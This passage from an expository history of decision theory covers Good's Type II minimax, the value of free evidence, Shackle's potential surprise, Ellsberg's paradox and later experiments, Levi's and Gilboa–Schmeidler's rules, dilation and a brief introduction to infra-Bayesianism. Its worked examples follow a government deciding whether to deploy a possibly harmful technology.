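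Good called the rule Type II minimax. Leonid Hurwicz had proposed the same idea in 1951 as a "generalised Bayes-minimax principle", and the American statistician Herbert Robbins also proposed it. Statisticians now usually call it Γ-minimax, after the Greek letter that stands for the set of admissible probabilities, and economists call it maxmin expected utility.

The rule lies between maximising expected utility and the worst-case rule. If the range for p shrinks to a single value, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule becomes the worst-case rule, and the government would ban the technology.

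The least favourable probability depends on the act. Banning the technology and building defences is worth −20 if the technology is safe and 50 if it is harmful, so its lowest expected utility is −19.3, at p = 0.01. Deployment and delay both do worst at p = 0.30. The choice between those two therefore depends only on the upper probability, and reducing the lower probability from 0.01 to one in a million would not affect it. If the range comes from a panel of advisers, the choice between deployment and delay depends only on the most pessimistic adviser's probability.

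As with the worst-case rule, the choice can change when every act gains the same amount in one state. Suppose the country would receive aid worth 1,200 units if the technology proved harmful. The payoffs in the harmful state are now 200 for deployment, 1,110 for delay and 1,200 for a ban. Every act now has a higher payoff in the harmful state than in the other, so the least favourable probability of harm is now 0.01. The lowest expected utilities are 101 for deployment, 80.4 for delay and 12 for a ban, and the choice changes from delay to deployment.

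### Three uses of "Type II"

Good used the label "Type II" for at least three different ideas. (Statisticians also speak of "Type II errors", which are failures to detect a real effect and have nothing to do with any of them.)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Type II minimax | Choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest |
| Type II probability | The probability of a statement that itself contains a probability |
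| Type II rationality | Maximise expected utility after counting the cost of thinking and calculating |

A Type II probability might be an official's probability of 0.8 that a panel of experts would put p below 0.1. Good thought that a hierarchy of probabilities could help people make better judgements. But anyone who gives every possible value of p a definite probability no longer has a range, because the values average to a single probability. If p must be either 0.01 or 0.30, and both are equally probable, the average is 0.155, and the government can use that figure to maximise expected utility.

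Type II rationality concerns when to stop thinking. Suppose a government knows that p is between 0.02 and 0.04. If it delays, the most it can lose by not knowing p exactly is 11.2 units, the advantage of deployment when p is 0.02. It should therefore not pay 15 units for a study that would determine p exactly. A government that knows p is between 0.1 and 0.4 should pay nothing for such a study, since delay is best throughout that range.

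Good used chess to explain why probabilities can change without new observations. A player can see the whole board, but a few minutes of analysis may change the probability they assign to winning. Good called such probabilities "evolving". With a clock running, the player has to act on their current probabilities and may later find that these were inconsistent. Type II rationality allows this, as long as the player does not knowingly stay inconsistent.

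The principle helped Good reconcile rival schools of statistics, because it meant that a quick conventional test might be worth using even if a full Bayesian analysis would be better in theory. He once counted 46,656 possible varieties of Bayesian, which he noted was more than the number of professional statisticians. He classified them by their answers to eleven questions, such as whether probabilities are precise and whether to allow for the time and effort theorising takes.

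The weakness of Type II rationality is that it can excuse almost any shortcut. Good writes in *Good Thinking* that people who call a method "good enough" are always applying Type II rationality. Checking such a claim means estimating the gain from further thought, which also takes thought. The range of 0.02 to 0.04 made the check easy because the largest possible gain was small. With a range of 0.01 to 0.30, a wrong choice could lose as much as 252 units, so there is more reason to keep thinking.

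### Testing the technology

Suppose the government can run a quick test before it chooses. A safe technology passes 90 per cent of the time and a harmful one passes 10 per cent of the time. A pass is nine times as likely for a safe technology as for a harmful one, so it divides the odds of harm by nine, while a failure multiplies them by nine. The table shows the result of applying the lowest-expectation rule after a pass and after a failure.

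| Results | Range of p | Lowest for deployment | Lowest for delay | Choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| No test | 0.01 to 0.30 | −230 | 22 | Delay |
| One pass | 0.001 to 0.045 | 50 | 62.7 | Delay |
| Two passes | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 94.2 | 69.2 | Deploy |
| One failure | 0.083 to 0.794 | −773.5 | −57.1 | Ban |

After one pass, the upper probability is about 0.045, which is still above the 0.032 at which deployment and delay are equally good. A second pass lowers it to about 0.005, so deployment becomes the choice. The second pass should divide the odds by nine again only if the two results are independent.

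A government that replaced the range with its midpoint would deploy one test sooner than a government that used the lowest-expectation rule. After one passed test, the midpoint is about 0.023, at which deployment has an expected utility of 74.4 and delay has 66.3.

Good defined the vagueness of a probability in two ways, as the difference between the upper and lower probabilities and as the difference between the upper and lower log odds. By the first definition, passing the test reduces vagueness from 0.29 to 0.044, while failing it raises vagueness to 0.71. By the second, vagueness is about 16 decibans in every row of the table, because each result moves both ends of the range by the same 9.5 decibans. After two passes the advisers all favour deployment, although their highest and lowest odds still differ by a factor of about 42.

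The gap stays the same only if everyone agrees about the accuracy of the test. Suppose they know only that a pass divides the odds by somewhere between 5 and 20. After one pass, p ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.079, and the gap has grown from 16 to 22 decibans. The new evidence has lowered both ends of the range but made the official's probability vaguer in log odds.

Good recommended what he called the device of imaginary results, in which people imagine some evidence before running any test, judge what they would believe after seeing it, and work backwards to what they must believe now. He summed it up in mock-biblical language: "Ye priors shall be known by their posteriors."

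Suppose the official thinks that harm would still be less likely than not after one failed test, but more likely than not after two. One failure multiplies the odds by 9, so the present odds must be below 1 to 9. Two failures multiply them by 81, so the present odds must be above 1 to 81. These judgements narrow the range from 0.01–0.30 to about 0.012–0.10. With the narrower range, the government should still delay, but a single pass would be enough for deployment. The reliability of this range depends on the official's judgement about failures that have not happened.

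### Why free evidence is worth having

In Keynes's theory, a probability is correct relative to whatever evidence a person has, which leaves open why they should look for more. Good gave an answer in his 1967 paper "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that, for someone who maximises expected utility, looking at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing without it.

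The proof relies on the fact that the person can always ignore the result. Suppose e is a possible result of a test. The expected utility of looking and then choosing is

Σ P(e) × (expected utility of the best act given e)

where the sum covers every possible result. For each result, the best act is at least as good as the act the person would have chosen without looking. The average over all the results must therefore be at least as good too. It is higher if some result that could occur would make another act strictly better.

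Suppose a government's single estimate of p is 0.05. Without the test, its best act is delay, with an expected utility of 62.

| Result | Probability of result | p after result | Best act | Expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Pass | 0.86 | 0.006 | Deploy | 93.6 |
| Failure | 0.14 | 0.321 | Delay | 18.6 |

The average is 0.86 × 93.6 + 0.14 × 18.6, or about 83.1. The test is therefore worth running if its expense and any delay would reduce that average by less than about 21 units. If p were 0.001, the government would deploy after either result, so the test would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm if it could be run without expense or delay.

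Others had found the result before. Graves says in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Savage had also proved it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?" Graves extended the theorem to people who learn something without becoming certain of it, such as someone who glimpses the colour of a cloth by candlelight.

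The theorem depends on several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". For example, looking at the evidence must not change the payoffs. Reading the last page of a detective novel first is free, but it may spoil the book. The person must expect to use the evidence sensibly. They must also have a single probability, because the result can fail for someone with a set of probabilities.

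Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem is about expected utility calculated with the person's own probabilities. Good later pointed out that, from the point of view of someone who knows more, a small amount of new evidence can be a disadvantage. Suppose an outsider knows that the technology is harmful. Without a test, a government with a p of 0.05 will delay and lose 90 units. With the test, there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology will pass and the government will deploy it, losing 1,000. The outsider therefore calculates an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 90 = 181 units with the test, compared with 90 without it.

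### Shackle and potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that business decisions did not rest on probabilities at all. Good argued that they rest on subjective probabilities, and presented his case to economists at a British Association symposium in 1953. His paper became a chapter in *Uncertainty and Business Decisions*, which Shackle co-edited. In *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*, Good (2003) describes the chapter as similar to "Rational Decisions".

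Shackle used "potential surprise" to mean how surprised a person would be if an event happened, given their current view of the world. An event that seems perfectly possible has a potential surprise of zero, and one that seems impossible has the maximum, which might be 10. Unlike probabilities, these numbers do not have to add up to a fixed total. If eight evenly matched horses enter a race, each has a one-eighth probability of winning, and adding a ninth lowers this to one-ninth. The potential surprise of each horse winning is zero in both races.

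Good preferred to relate surprise to probability. He discussed an index proposed by the American mathematician Warren Weaver, which divides the average probability of what might happen by the probability of what did happen. In a lottery with 1,000 equal tickets, the index is 1 whichever ticket wins, so the result is improbable but not surprising. If a technology has a 0.01 probability of being harmful, the average probability is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, and the index for harm is about 98.

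Shackle's theory has had a small revival in risk analysis. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that it solves the problem of scenarios nobody has thought of. He searched the website of the journal *Risk Analysis* for Shackle's name and his theory's name, and found only two papers, both written or co-written by Derbyshire himself. Similar searches of three other journals in the field found nothing.

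In the first full paper in *Risk Analysis*, published in 1981, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who would not trust any list of scenarios because he worried about the missing ones. They suggested adding a category for everything else. Shackle had proposed a similar "residual hypothesis", but he thought it would not work with probabilities, because nobody knows how much probability to give it. If analysts give it too little, they must later take probability away from known dangers and assign it to new ones.

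Derbyshire adds that people tend to underestimate such categories. Someone may give a low probability to being late tomorrow, but arrive at a higher total when asked separately about oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way. He also repeats an example by Feduzi and Runde, in which a woman estimates the proportion of red and black balls in an urn, then draws a yellow one. If she gave every other colour a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem cannot raise that probability above zero, and she has to start again with a new list of possible colours.

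She could have avoided this by giving other colours some probability in advance, but she would have needed a way to decide how much. Turing's estimate for new species would not have helped, since it would have been zero if she had already seen several balls of each colour.

Good's ranges offer a partial answer without giving up probability. Lower probabilities do not have to add up to 1 either. If the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.30, the lower probability of harm is 0.01 and that of safety is 0.70, which leaves 0.29 uncommitted. A government could likewise give "something else" a range from 0 to 0.2, so that a new scenario could take up some of that probability without reducing the lower probability of any known danger. The government would still have to choose the 0.2 and could make the same underestimate that Derbyshire describes.

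Potential surprise avoids that choice, but it does not reflect how risk grows with the number of hazards. In Shackle's system, the potential surprise of "one or another of these events" equals that of the least surprising event on the list, so a hundred separate hazards are no more worrying together than the worst of them is alone. An agency licensing a hundred plants, each with an independent 0.01 probability of an accident, needs to know that the probability of at least one accident is about 0.63.

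Shackle's theory of choice also leaves much to individual judgment. For each act, a person concentrates on two "focus outcomes", the gain and the loss that most attract attention because of their size and plausibility. For deployment, these might be a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000. Two officials can agree about how surprising each outcome would be and still disagree about which is more striking, and the theory gives neither a reason to change their mind. Like Hurwicz's rule, it ignores all outcomes between these two.

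Derbyshire's main practical example is the British government's decision to model the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020 before imposing a strict quarantine. The models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. He cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and argues that the delay permanently removed the option of containing the outbreak with little harm. The example is a strong argument against relying on one doubtful estimate when the effects of waiting can't be reversed. But it does not favour potential surprise over ranges of probability, since a government applying the lowest-expectation rule to a wide range of transmission rates could also have decided to act sooner.

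He is more persuasive about the value of imagination. In another of his examples, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the car must either hit pedestrians or crash into a wall and kill its passengers. A person with time to think would look for a third option instead of calculating which of the two was better. Similarly, a government that had considered only deploying or banning a technology could delay and test it, an option that none of the rules for choosing between acts would have suggested.

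### Evidence for vague hypotheses

In his mathematical interpretation of Keynes's *Treatise*, Marsay argues that economists have mostly worked as if they could ignore even the possibility of radical uncertainty. He thinks they need an account of it, such as Keynes's, before they can judge whether ignoring it is reasonable. Good's ranges provide another account, but they deal only with vague probabilities, and hypotheses can be vague too.

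The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives a definite probability to any sequence of tosses, but the hypothesis that it is biased does not, because the probability depends on the size of the bias. One way to weigh the evidence for a vague hypothesis like this is to use its best-fitting version, which here is the bias that makes the observed tosses most probable. Statisticians call this way of picking a value maximum likelihood. In *Good Thinking*, Good traces it back to Daniel Bernoulli and warns that it can lead to "absurd conclusions" when samples are small.

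Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 1/1,024. The best-fitting bias is that the coin always lands heads, which makes ten heads certain. The evidence therefore favours "biased" by a factor of 1,024, or 30.1 decibans. If we treat all biases as equally probable instead of using the best-fitting one, the average probability of ten heads is 1/11, and the factor is 1,024/11, or about 93 (19.7 decibans).

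Using the best-fitting member avoids having to say how probable each bias is, but it can make a vague hypothesis look good whatever happens. Suppose the coin gives six heads and four tails. If we use the best-fitting coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the evidence favours "biased" by 0.9 decibans. Averaging the biases evenly instead favours "fair" by 3.5 decibans, because most biased coins would have given a more lopsided result.

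The fault is clearer with a vaguer hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a hidden mechanism fixed the order of the ten tosses in advance, without specifying the order. Some order will match any result perfectly, so the best-fitting order always beats a fair coin by 30.1 decibans, even if the tosses look random. If the mechanism was equally likely to fix any of the 1,024 possible orders, the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

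Turing avoided this mistake with the repeated letters VG by dividing the initial probability by 676, the number of possible pairs. If he had used only the best-fitting pair, the final odds in favour of a rule would have been about 41,000 to 1 instead of 60 to 1.

The best-fitting version of a vague hypothesis is more useful for setting an upper limit on how strongly the evidence could favour that hypothesis. For example, if even the best-fitting bias explains a series of coin tosses no better than a fair coin does, there is no reason to suspect a bias. But a government should not treat the upper limit as the weight of evidence, particularly when the hypothesis is that a technology is harmful in some way.

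This would go wrong in the test of the technology, because "harmful" includes a technology whose harm the test can never detect, and which therefore always passes. A safe technology passes twice with probability only 0.81, so two passes would favour this kind of harm, which fits the results best, over safety by a factor of 1/0.81, or about 1.2. The upper probability of harm would rise from 0.30 to about 0.35, and no number of passes could reassure the government.

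Ignoring the undetectable kind would also be a mistake. Suppose one harmful technology in ten always passes the test and the others pass 10 per cent of the time. The probability that a harmful technology passes twice is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, instead of the 0.01 assumed earlier. The upper probability of harm after two passes is about 0.055, so under the lowest-expectation rule the government should still delay. It would need a different test, because nearly all the remaining danger would come from technologies that always pass this one, and further passes would not change the decision.

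## Ellsberg and choice with sets of probabilities, 1961 to 2026

Good's theory allows a person to have a range of probabilities, but a follower of Savage could reply that people still choose as if they had settled on one. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described two simple choices for which that isn't true. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, and became famous a decade later for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

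### The three-colour urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
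| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Suppose someone with these preferences assigns probabilities r, b and y to red, black and yellow. All the bets have the same prize, so preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions, whatever the person knows about the urn and however much they value $100.

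The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share should not affect the choice between them. Bets III and IV are the same as I and II except that yellow pays $100 in both. A smaller group prefers II to I and III to IV, which violates the principle in the opposite direction.

The rules that use no probabilities do not explain the choices either. Ellsberg pointed out that all four bets have the same best and worst payoffs, so the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule rank the two bets in each pair equally. Minimax regret does too. The lowest-expectation rule does explain the choices, because the lowest chance of winning is higher for bet I (1/3) than for bet II (0), and higher for bet IV (2/3) than for bet III (1/3).

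Ellsberg called what people seemed to dislike about bets II and III "ambiguity". Ambiguity depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is, and whether parts of it conflict. It is therefore not simply the opposite of Keynes's weight of argument. A new expert report that contradicts earlier ones adds weight, but may leave a government less confident in any estimate.

His own rule mixes a best estimate with the lowest expectation. It gives each act the score

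ρ × expected utility at the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected utility

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Suppose the government's range for the probability of harm is 0.01 to 0.30 and its best estimate is 0.02. Deployment scores 78ρ − 230(1 − ρ) and delay scores 66.8ρ + 22(1 − ρ), so the government should deploy only if ρ is above about 0.96. Ellsberg later added a term for the highest expected utility, to allow for people who prefer the less familiar bet. He considered them just as reasonable as the majority.

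### Later experiments

Ellsberg put the choices to colleagues, mostly economists and statisticians, and gave them time to reconsider, but he did not run a controlled experiment. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Savage himself broke them and, after reflection, wanted to stand by his choices, though Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

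A much larger study shows that the preference is widespread but not very strong. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students valued bets on a transparent urn, which held eight balls numbered 1 to 8, and on an opaque urn, in which some numbers might be missing and others repeated. When the bets offered gains, the average student in every country valued those on the opaque urn less. The difference was equivalent to lowering the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points.

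For losses, the aversion to unknown odds was only about 3 points, and in Nigeria the average student preferred the opaque urn. The aversion was strongest when the probability of a loss was small, the case most like a rare disaster, although the students could lose no more than €20. Students differed widely, and the best model, which included sex, age and field of study, explained only 3 per cent of the variation.

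Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, repeated a 1980s experiment as part of a study with 804 American participants, following a preregistered plan. The tendency to avoid ambiguity was again modest (a Cramér's V of 0.18, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The study also supported the idea that people avoid the unknown urn partly because others might judge them for losing, a reason unrelated to the probabilities.

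Another reason to avoid the unknown urn is that the experimenter may know what is in it, and it is sensible to be wary of a bet offered by someone better informed. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* (2024) reports an experiment that removed the experimenter's advantage but left the odds unknown. The participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

Some people avoid unknown odds even when these can only help them. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, described a bet that pays $3 if two balls drawn from the same urn match in colour. The first ball goes back before the second draw. If a share q of the balls is red and the rest are blue, the chance of a match is

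q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)²

which is never below one-half. An urn of unknown composition is therefore at least as good as an even bet. Yet 55 per cent of 708 American participants valued it less than a single draw, on a colour of their choice, from an urn known to be half red and half blue. On average they valued the single draw at $1.18 and the two-ball bet at $1.01.

Misunderstanding does not seem to fully explain the undervaluation. One group of 179 participants also valued two-ball bets on urns with limits on the number of red balls, and they correctly valued the more lopsided urns more highly. They still undervalued the wholly unknown urn as much as everyone else did. But people who undervalued it also tended to undervalue complicated bets with known odds, so they may have disliked complexity as much as ambiguity. Jabarian and Lazarus also could not rule out that some participants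 thought the urn's contents might change between draws.

These results are a problem for the lowest-expectation rule as an account of behaviour, since someone who followed it and understood the bet would not pay to avoid the unknown urn. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) similarly reports that Ellsberg's pattern was just as frequent in a design where it meant choosing an act that was worse in every state.

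Not everyone's choices need a set of probabilities to describe them. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of one-third, and the other two had unknown probabilities. The participants' choices were as consistent with expected utility as those of people in a matching experiment where all the probabilities were known. A model with a range of probabilities was the better fit for 43 per cent of participants, and a model with equal probabilities for 45 per cent.

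### Can a common choice be irrational?

The experiments show that many people do not choose as if they had a single probability for every event, but not that these people choose well. A majority can make the same mistake, as the two-ball bet suggests. Savage never claimed that everyone obeys his postulates. He presented them as principles that people would want to follow once they had thought about them, so the strongest evidence against him would come from people, himself included, who rejected a postulate after thinking it over. In a 1962 letter, he acknowledged that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument.

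The American statistician Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same issue of the journal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before drawing the ball. Package A is bet I if the coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails. Package B is bet II if it lands heads and bet III if it lands tails. Anyone with the usual preferences gets the bet they like better from package A, however the coin lands. But whatever the ball's color, each package wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other. Both packages therefore give an even chance of $100, and there is no reason to prefer A.

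Raiffa concluded that the original preferences were a mistake. Ellsberg thought that the coin had changed the problem. Bets II and III each have unknown odds, but more black balls would make one bet better and the other worse, so combining them removes the ambiguity. On this view, the value of a package is not an average of the values of its parts. Someone who finds that unacceptable should side with Raiffa. The later disputes about plans and evidence also depend on whether the value of a package must be such an average.

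### Three tennis matches

"Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making" (1982), by the Swedish philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, illustrates the role of information with an example in which Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in match A and expects them to be very evenly matched. She has never heard of the players in match B. In match C, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which.

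If she must give a single probability of winning, one-half seems right for each player in all three matches. But for match A, nearly all her evidence supports a figure close to one-half. For match B, it is compatible with almost any figure, and for match C, it supports figures near 0 and near 1 but not those in between. An interval from 0 to 1 would not distinguish match B from match C, so Gärdenfors and Sahlin used a set of probabilities and a measure of how reliable each one is.

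Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, a person discards every probability whose reliability falls below a cut-off, then applies the lowest-expectation rule to the rest. Suppose good evidence supports a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.03, and only one doubtful study supports figures as high as 0.30. If the cut-off is strict enough to exclude that study, the lowest expected utility is 67 for deployment and 65.2 for delay, so the government should deploy. If the study is kept, the government should delay. The rule gives a reason to ignore a badly supported warning, but the choice depends on the cut-off, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin left to the person's willingness to take risks.

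### Levi's rule

The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought caution should come in later. In "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (1974), he proposed that a person first keep every act that is best under at least one admissible probability and drop the rest. With a range from 0.01 to 0.30, the government should keep deployment and delay as options and drop the ban, which is not best at any probability in the range.

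For Levi, the government cannot tell which of the two surviving acts has the higher expected utility, but that does not make them equally good. He allowed it to choose between them on other grounds, such as security, meaning how bad the worst result could be. Delay can lose 90 units and deployment 1,000, so a government that cares about security should delay.

The lowest-expectation rule also favours delay here, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose a disease has one of two causes, and doctors know nothing about which is more likely. Drug A is worth 100 against the first cause and 0 against the second, and the reverse is true of drug B. A painkiller is worth 45 in either case. Whatever the probability of each cause, one of the drugs has an expected utility of at least 50, so Levi's rule drops the painkiller. The lowest-expectation rule selects the painkiller, because each drug's lowest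 expected utility is 0.

There is a good argument for Levi's rule, even though it seems reckless in this example. Tossing a coin to decide between the drugs has an expected utility of 50 whatever the cause, which is better than the painkiller's 45. The painkiller is therefore attractive only if the doctors cannot or will not toss a coin. More generally, suppose the set of probabilities includes its end points and all the values between them. If an act is not best under any probability in the set, then some random mixture of the other acts has a higher expected utility under every one of them.

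A more serious difficulty is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. If drug B is unavailable, drug A and the painkiller are each best under some probabilities, and a doctor who values security prescribes the painkiller. Once drug B is available, the painkiller is no longer best under any of them, so the doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Minimax regret has the same weakness, but the lowest-expectation rule avoids it because it scores each act separately.

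### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Good and others had proposed the lowest-expectation rule by the early 1950s, but no theorem like Savage's supported it. The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied one in "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior" (1989). They kept the familiar requirements that a person can rank any two acts, that the rankings are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

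They changed the requirement called independence. In its full form, independence requires that if two acts are equally good, mixing each with the same third act by tossing a coin produces two equally good mixtures. Most people like a bet on black and a bet on yellow from Ellsberg's urn equally. Mixing the bet on yellow with itself changes nothing, so its chance of winning is still anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Mixing the bet on black with the bet on yellow gives a chance of exactly 1/3, however many balls are black. Full independence requires a person to be indifferent between these two mixtures.

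Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two weaker axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant payoff does not change their order |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either |

A constant payoff cannot offset the uncertainty in another act, so mixing two acts with the same constant payoff, in the same proportions, should not change which one a person prefers. Mixing two uncertain acts may offset some of their uncertainty, and under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally ranked acts is at least as good as either. The theorem is that a person satisfies all the axioms exactly when they rank acts by lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Their preferences determine this set uniquely if it is required to include its limits and all mixtures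 of its members.

The theorem shows what someone must accept to follow the rule, but it does not show which set to use. The set can reflect a person's caution as well as their evidence. Suppose a government's evidence supports a range from 0.01 to 0.30, but it chooses as if the range were 0.01 to 0.10. The government may have other information or may just be less cautious, and its choices alone cannot show which.

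### When learning widens the range

New evidence can widen a set of probabilities, whatever the evidence turns out to be. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman called this dilation in 1993 and worked out when it happens.

Suppose long records show that exactly 2 per cent of technologies of a certain kind are harmful, and that half of all technologies of that kind contain a certain additive. Nobody recorded whether the harmful ones contained it. The government's probability of harm is 0.02. At that probability, deployment is worth 78 and delay 66.8, so the government should deploy.

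An inspector now offers to check for the additive for free. If all the harmful technologies contain it, the probability of harm is 0.04 with the additive and 0 without it. If none of them do, the probability is 0 with the additive and 0.04 without it. So after either result, the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 0.04. The lowest expected utility is 56 for deployment and 63.6 for delay, so the lowest-expectation rule requires delay.

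The government can foresee that it will delay whether or not the inspector finds the additive. Judged by its present probability of 0.02, learning the result would lower its expected utility from 78 to 66.8. It should therefore give up as much as 11.2 units of utility to stop the inspector from reporting what he finds. Good's theorem rules this out for anyone with a single probability.

If the government could choose a complete plan before the inspection, it would decide to deploy regardless of what the inspector found, because that plan is worth 78 under every probability in the set. But following the same rule once it had the result, it would abandon the plan. In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used cases like this to argue that ambiguity aversion is better understood as a mistake than as a rational attitude.

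Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that there is nothing wrong with the wider range itself. The 2 per cent figure described a large group, and after the inspection the government knows that its technology belongs to a smaller group with no records. In the same way, Gibbon's doctor could have made the published life tables less useful to Gibbon. This is a convincing defence of what the government believes, but it does not explain why a government should delay after either result when it would have deployed without inspecting.

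One way to restore consistency is to make the plan and keep to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. The government looks at the information, deploys as planned and gets its 78 units. But it has to deploy even though, given what it now knows, delay is better by its own rule. If it can't trust itself to do that, it has to avoid the information.

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another solution, restricting the sets of probabilities that a person may use. The set must contain every combination of what the person might believe after one result with what they might believe after another. The government would therefore have to allow that the probability of harm could be 0.04 both with and without the additive, or 0 in both cases. Its range before the inspection would then be 0 to 0.04, so it would delay from the start and not change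 its decision afterwards. Its choices would be consistent, but it would have to ignore the one thing it knew for certain, that 2 per cent of these technologies are harmful.

Levi's rule avoids the forced reversal, because deployment is best at some probabilities between 0 and 0.04 and delay is best at others. The government may therefore carry out its plan. But a rule this permissive can also allow a series of choices that makes no sense as a whole, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). Suppose the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.30, and a bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other.

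| Bet | Technology is harmful | Technology is safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | −£85 | +£20 |
| Second | +£90 | −£15 |
| Both | +£5 | +£5 |

Each bet is favourable at one end of the range of probabilities and unfavourable at the other, so Levi's rule permits an official to refuse either one. An official who refuses both has turned down a guaranteed £5. If the official knows that both bets are coming and applies the rule to whole plans, the rule forbids refusing both, because that plan is not best under any probability in the range. This works only if the official still takes account of having refused the first bet when the second arrives. All these replies therefore have drawbacks, because someone who uses a set of probabilities must sometimes stick to past plans, avoid information or give up some of what they know.

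### Outcomes missing from the list

All these rules assume that the person can list the possible states. The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that this assumption is the problem. Using a set of probabilities doesn't help if they all cover the same incomplete list of states. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability to its invention, because anyone who could describe it would already have invented it.

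Kay and King recommend starting with the question "What is going on here?" and looking for a plan that would work tolerably well in many different futures. One of their examples is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' probabilities that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent, and Kay and King think these figures obscured the uncertainty instead of clarifying it. The example supports using ranges better than it supports their larger claim, because whether bin Laden was in the compound had only two possible answers, while the possible consequences of a raid were much harder to list.

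A Bayesian can reply that a catch-all hypothesis, like the "something else" column in a decision table, completes the list. But someone must then give the catch-all a starting probability and, to update it on new evidence, say how probable that evidence would be if an unknown theory were true.

Suppose the catch-all hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.05, and something happens that had a probability of 0.001 under every listed theory. If the event's probability under the catch-all is also 0.001, the catch-all stays at 0.05, but if it is 0.1, the catch-all rises to about 0.84. The evidence does not determine which figure to use, because the catch-all does not describe anything.

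In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. The person shifts some probability from the old possibilities to the new one but keeps the odds between the old ones the same. Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery can affect the old possibilities unequally. For example, an official who learns of a new way for harmful technologies to pass safety tests has a reason to assign higher odds to harm.

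The catch-all is most useful for showing how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to change the decision. With a probability of harm of 0.02, deployment beats delay by 11.2 units. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.01, this advantage disappears only if deployment is about 1,100 units worse than delay in the outcomes nobody has thought of. The government can ask whether something that bad is plausible for this technology. But it still has no evidence for the 0.01, and Kay and King are right that writing the number down doesn't change that.

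### Infra-Bayesianism

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy began developing infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel in 2020 as a theory of how an artificial agent could learn in a world too complicated for it to model. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. That is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it predicts, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent and everything else.

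An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. For example, the set might contain all distributions in which every second digit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the other digits. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set, as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The agent can also hold several such hypotheses, give each a probability and learn which ones fit its observations.

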